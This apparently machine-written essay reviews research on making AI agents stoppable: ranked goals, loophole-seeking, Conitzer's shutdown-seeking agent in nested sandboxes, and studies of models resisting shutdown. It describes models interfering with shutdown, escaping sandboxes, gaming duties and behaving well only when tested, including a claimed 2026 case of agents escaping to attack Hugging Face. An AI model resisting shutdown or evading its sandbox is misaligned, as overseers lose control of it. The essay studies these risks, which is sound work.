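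Giving obedience to stop commands absolute priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose sending a routine email has a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a future stop command. An agent that puts the chance of obeying above everything else must not send the email, however useful it is. It might never do any work, or it might spend all its time guarding the stop button. Applying the priority only to commands that people have already given avoids this, but leaves the agent free to prevent the next command. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such rules are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, but say they can still be applied if other systems around the agent can bring it to a safe state.

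*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses ranked goals. Utility indifference gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working, and the paper addresses this by adding a measure of whether the button still works. Its main theorem covers a single step, but an office agent may take hundreds.

According to *Absolutist AI*, any absolute duty gives an agent a reason to look for loopholes. An agent that must never "disable" its button might move the button to another room. The designer then has to specify the duty precisely and train the agent to follow it as intended, which is the same difficulty developers face with any other goal.

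### An agent that wants to be shut down

Conitzer takes the opposite approach, making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent does useful work only because it has not found a way to shut itself down. Martin and colleagues, and later Goldstein and Robinson, had already discussed agents of this kind. Such an agent deliberately breaks Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed.

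Conitzer's design places the agent inside two sandboxes (restricted computing environments), one within the other. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button between them. Any ability that would worry the developers should let the agent escape the inner sandbox before it can use that ability to do harm.

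For example, developers who worry that an agent will gain unrestricted access to the internet can set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits, and tell the agent about the page. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they can let it open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about other people's beliefs, which have to be easier than manipulating the staff. When OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in July 2026, they went on to attack Hugging Face. Under Conitzer's design, they should have visited the shutdown page first.

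Conitzer's design has an advantage over a button that only people can press. The agent would have a strong incentive to set off the alarm itself, so nobody has to recognise the danger when it appears. People may be unable to judge a very capable system, and they may be tempted to keep using it for its benefits.

But the goal needs careful wording. An agent whose only goal is to be off could destroy far more than itself to get there, or create other AI systems to keep it off. It might first help similar agents shut down so that they might do the same for it. Conitzer wants the agent to shut down quickly and change little else, but admits that this may be hard to specify exactly. Training could also produce an agent that appears to have the right goal during testing but pursues a different one elsewhere.

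He lists four assumptions under which the scheme would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system:

1. Below every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
3. That system escapes immediately and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

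If all four assumptions hold, some system will shut itself down before anyone builds a dangerous one, and the developers will go no further. The second fails if abilities make a large jump. The fourth may be the hardest to rely on, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off can strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer recognises this danger and says people would have to study each shutdown before continuing. He presents the scheme as an extra safeguard to use alongside others, not as a reason to develop AI faster.

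### What tests of real models add

Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues found some frontier models interfered with a shutdown that their instructions told them to allow, and that how often they did so depended on the model and the wording.

Researchers disagree about what this means. Thorstad points out that the evidence comes from a single study of one task, which involved no serious harm, and that most of the models tested gave little sign of a general tendency to resist. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the three models they examined. The behaviour may therefore have come from ambiguity about which instruction took priority rather than from a drive to stay on. Either cause is a problem for operators, because people write stop instructions in a hurry and cannot test every wording in advance.

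Good behaviour in tests may also fail to carry over to new situations. Thorstad discusses a model by Krakovna and Kramar in which training determines an agent's goals for the situations it has met but not for any others. Suppose a new situation offers one way to shut down and nine ways to continue indefinitely. For every set of goals that favours shutting down, there are nine equally likely sets that favour continuing, so a sufficiently patient agent would shut down at most one time in ten.

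Thorstad finds the equal likelihood implausible because language models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that refuses to help steal a garden snake will probably also refuse to help steal an albino snake. He is probably right that one in ten is far too pessimistic, but some generalisation does not guarantee that every stop will work. A reviewer should ask for tests in which the stop command arrives at an awkward moment, in unfamiliar wording or during a valuable task. The results should be treated as evidence only about the version of the agent that was tested.

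### Limits that remain with a willing agent

Even an agent that accepted every genuine stop command and protected the button could do harm before anyone stopped it, as in the refund example. Making it wait for permission before each decision would slow it to the person's speed, which the company probably chose an automated system to avoid.

An agent that reliably obeys is still dangerous if its operator is careless, because its willingness to be stopped doesn't make people notice harm. In the off-switch game, the switch adds nothing if the person misses every bad action, since the agent waits for permission and always gets it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an agent can be fully corrigible without benefiting people, and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible.

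Obeying a stop command does not reverse what the agent did before it. Other systems that the agent has built or trained will not automatically obey either, which is why Soares and colleagues wanted agents to preserve people's control as the agents change. If an agent that is willing to stop trains a replacement on its own records, the replacement may learn to do the work without learning to stop.

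Finally, stopping a system can itself do harm. *The Law of Stop* notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. An agent that obeys every stop command will also obey mistaken ones. Conitzer describes a danger that builds more slowly, in which a powerful system works so well for so long that people come to depend on it, and then one day it finds a way to shut itself down. An agent can help by reporting what a stop will interrupt, as long as it does so while stopping and does not wait for a reply.
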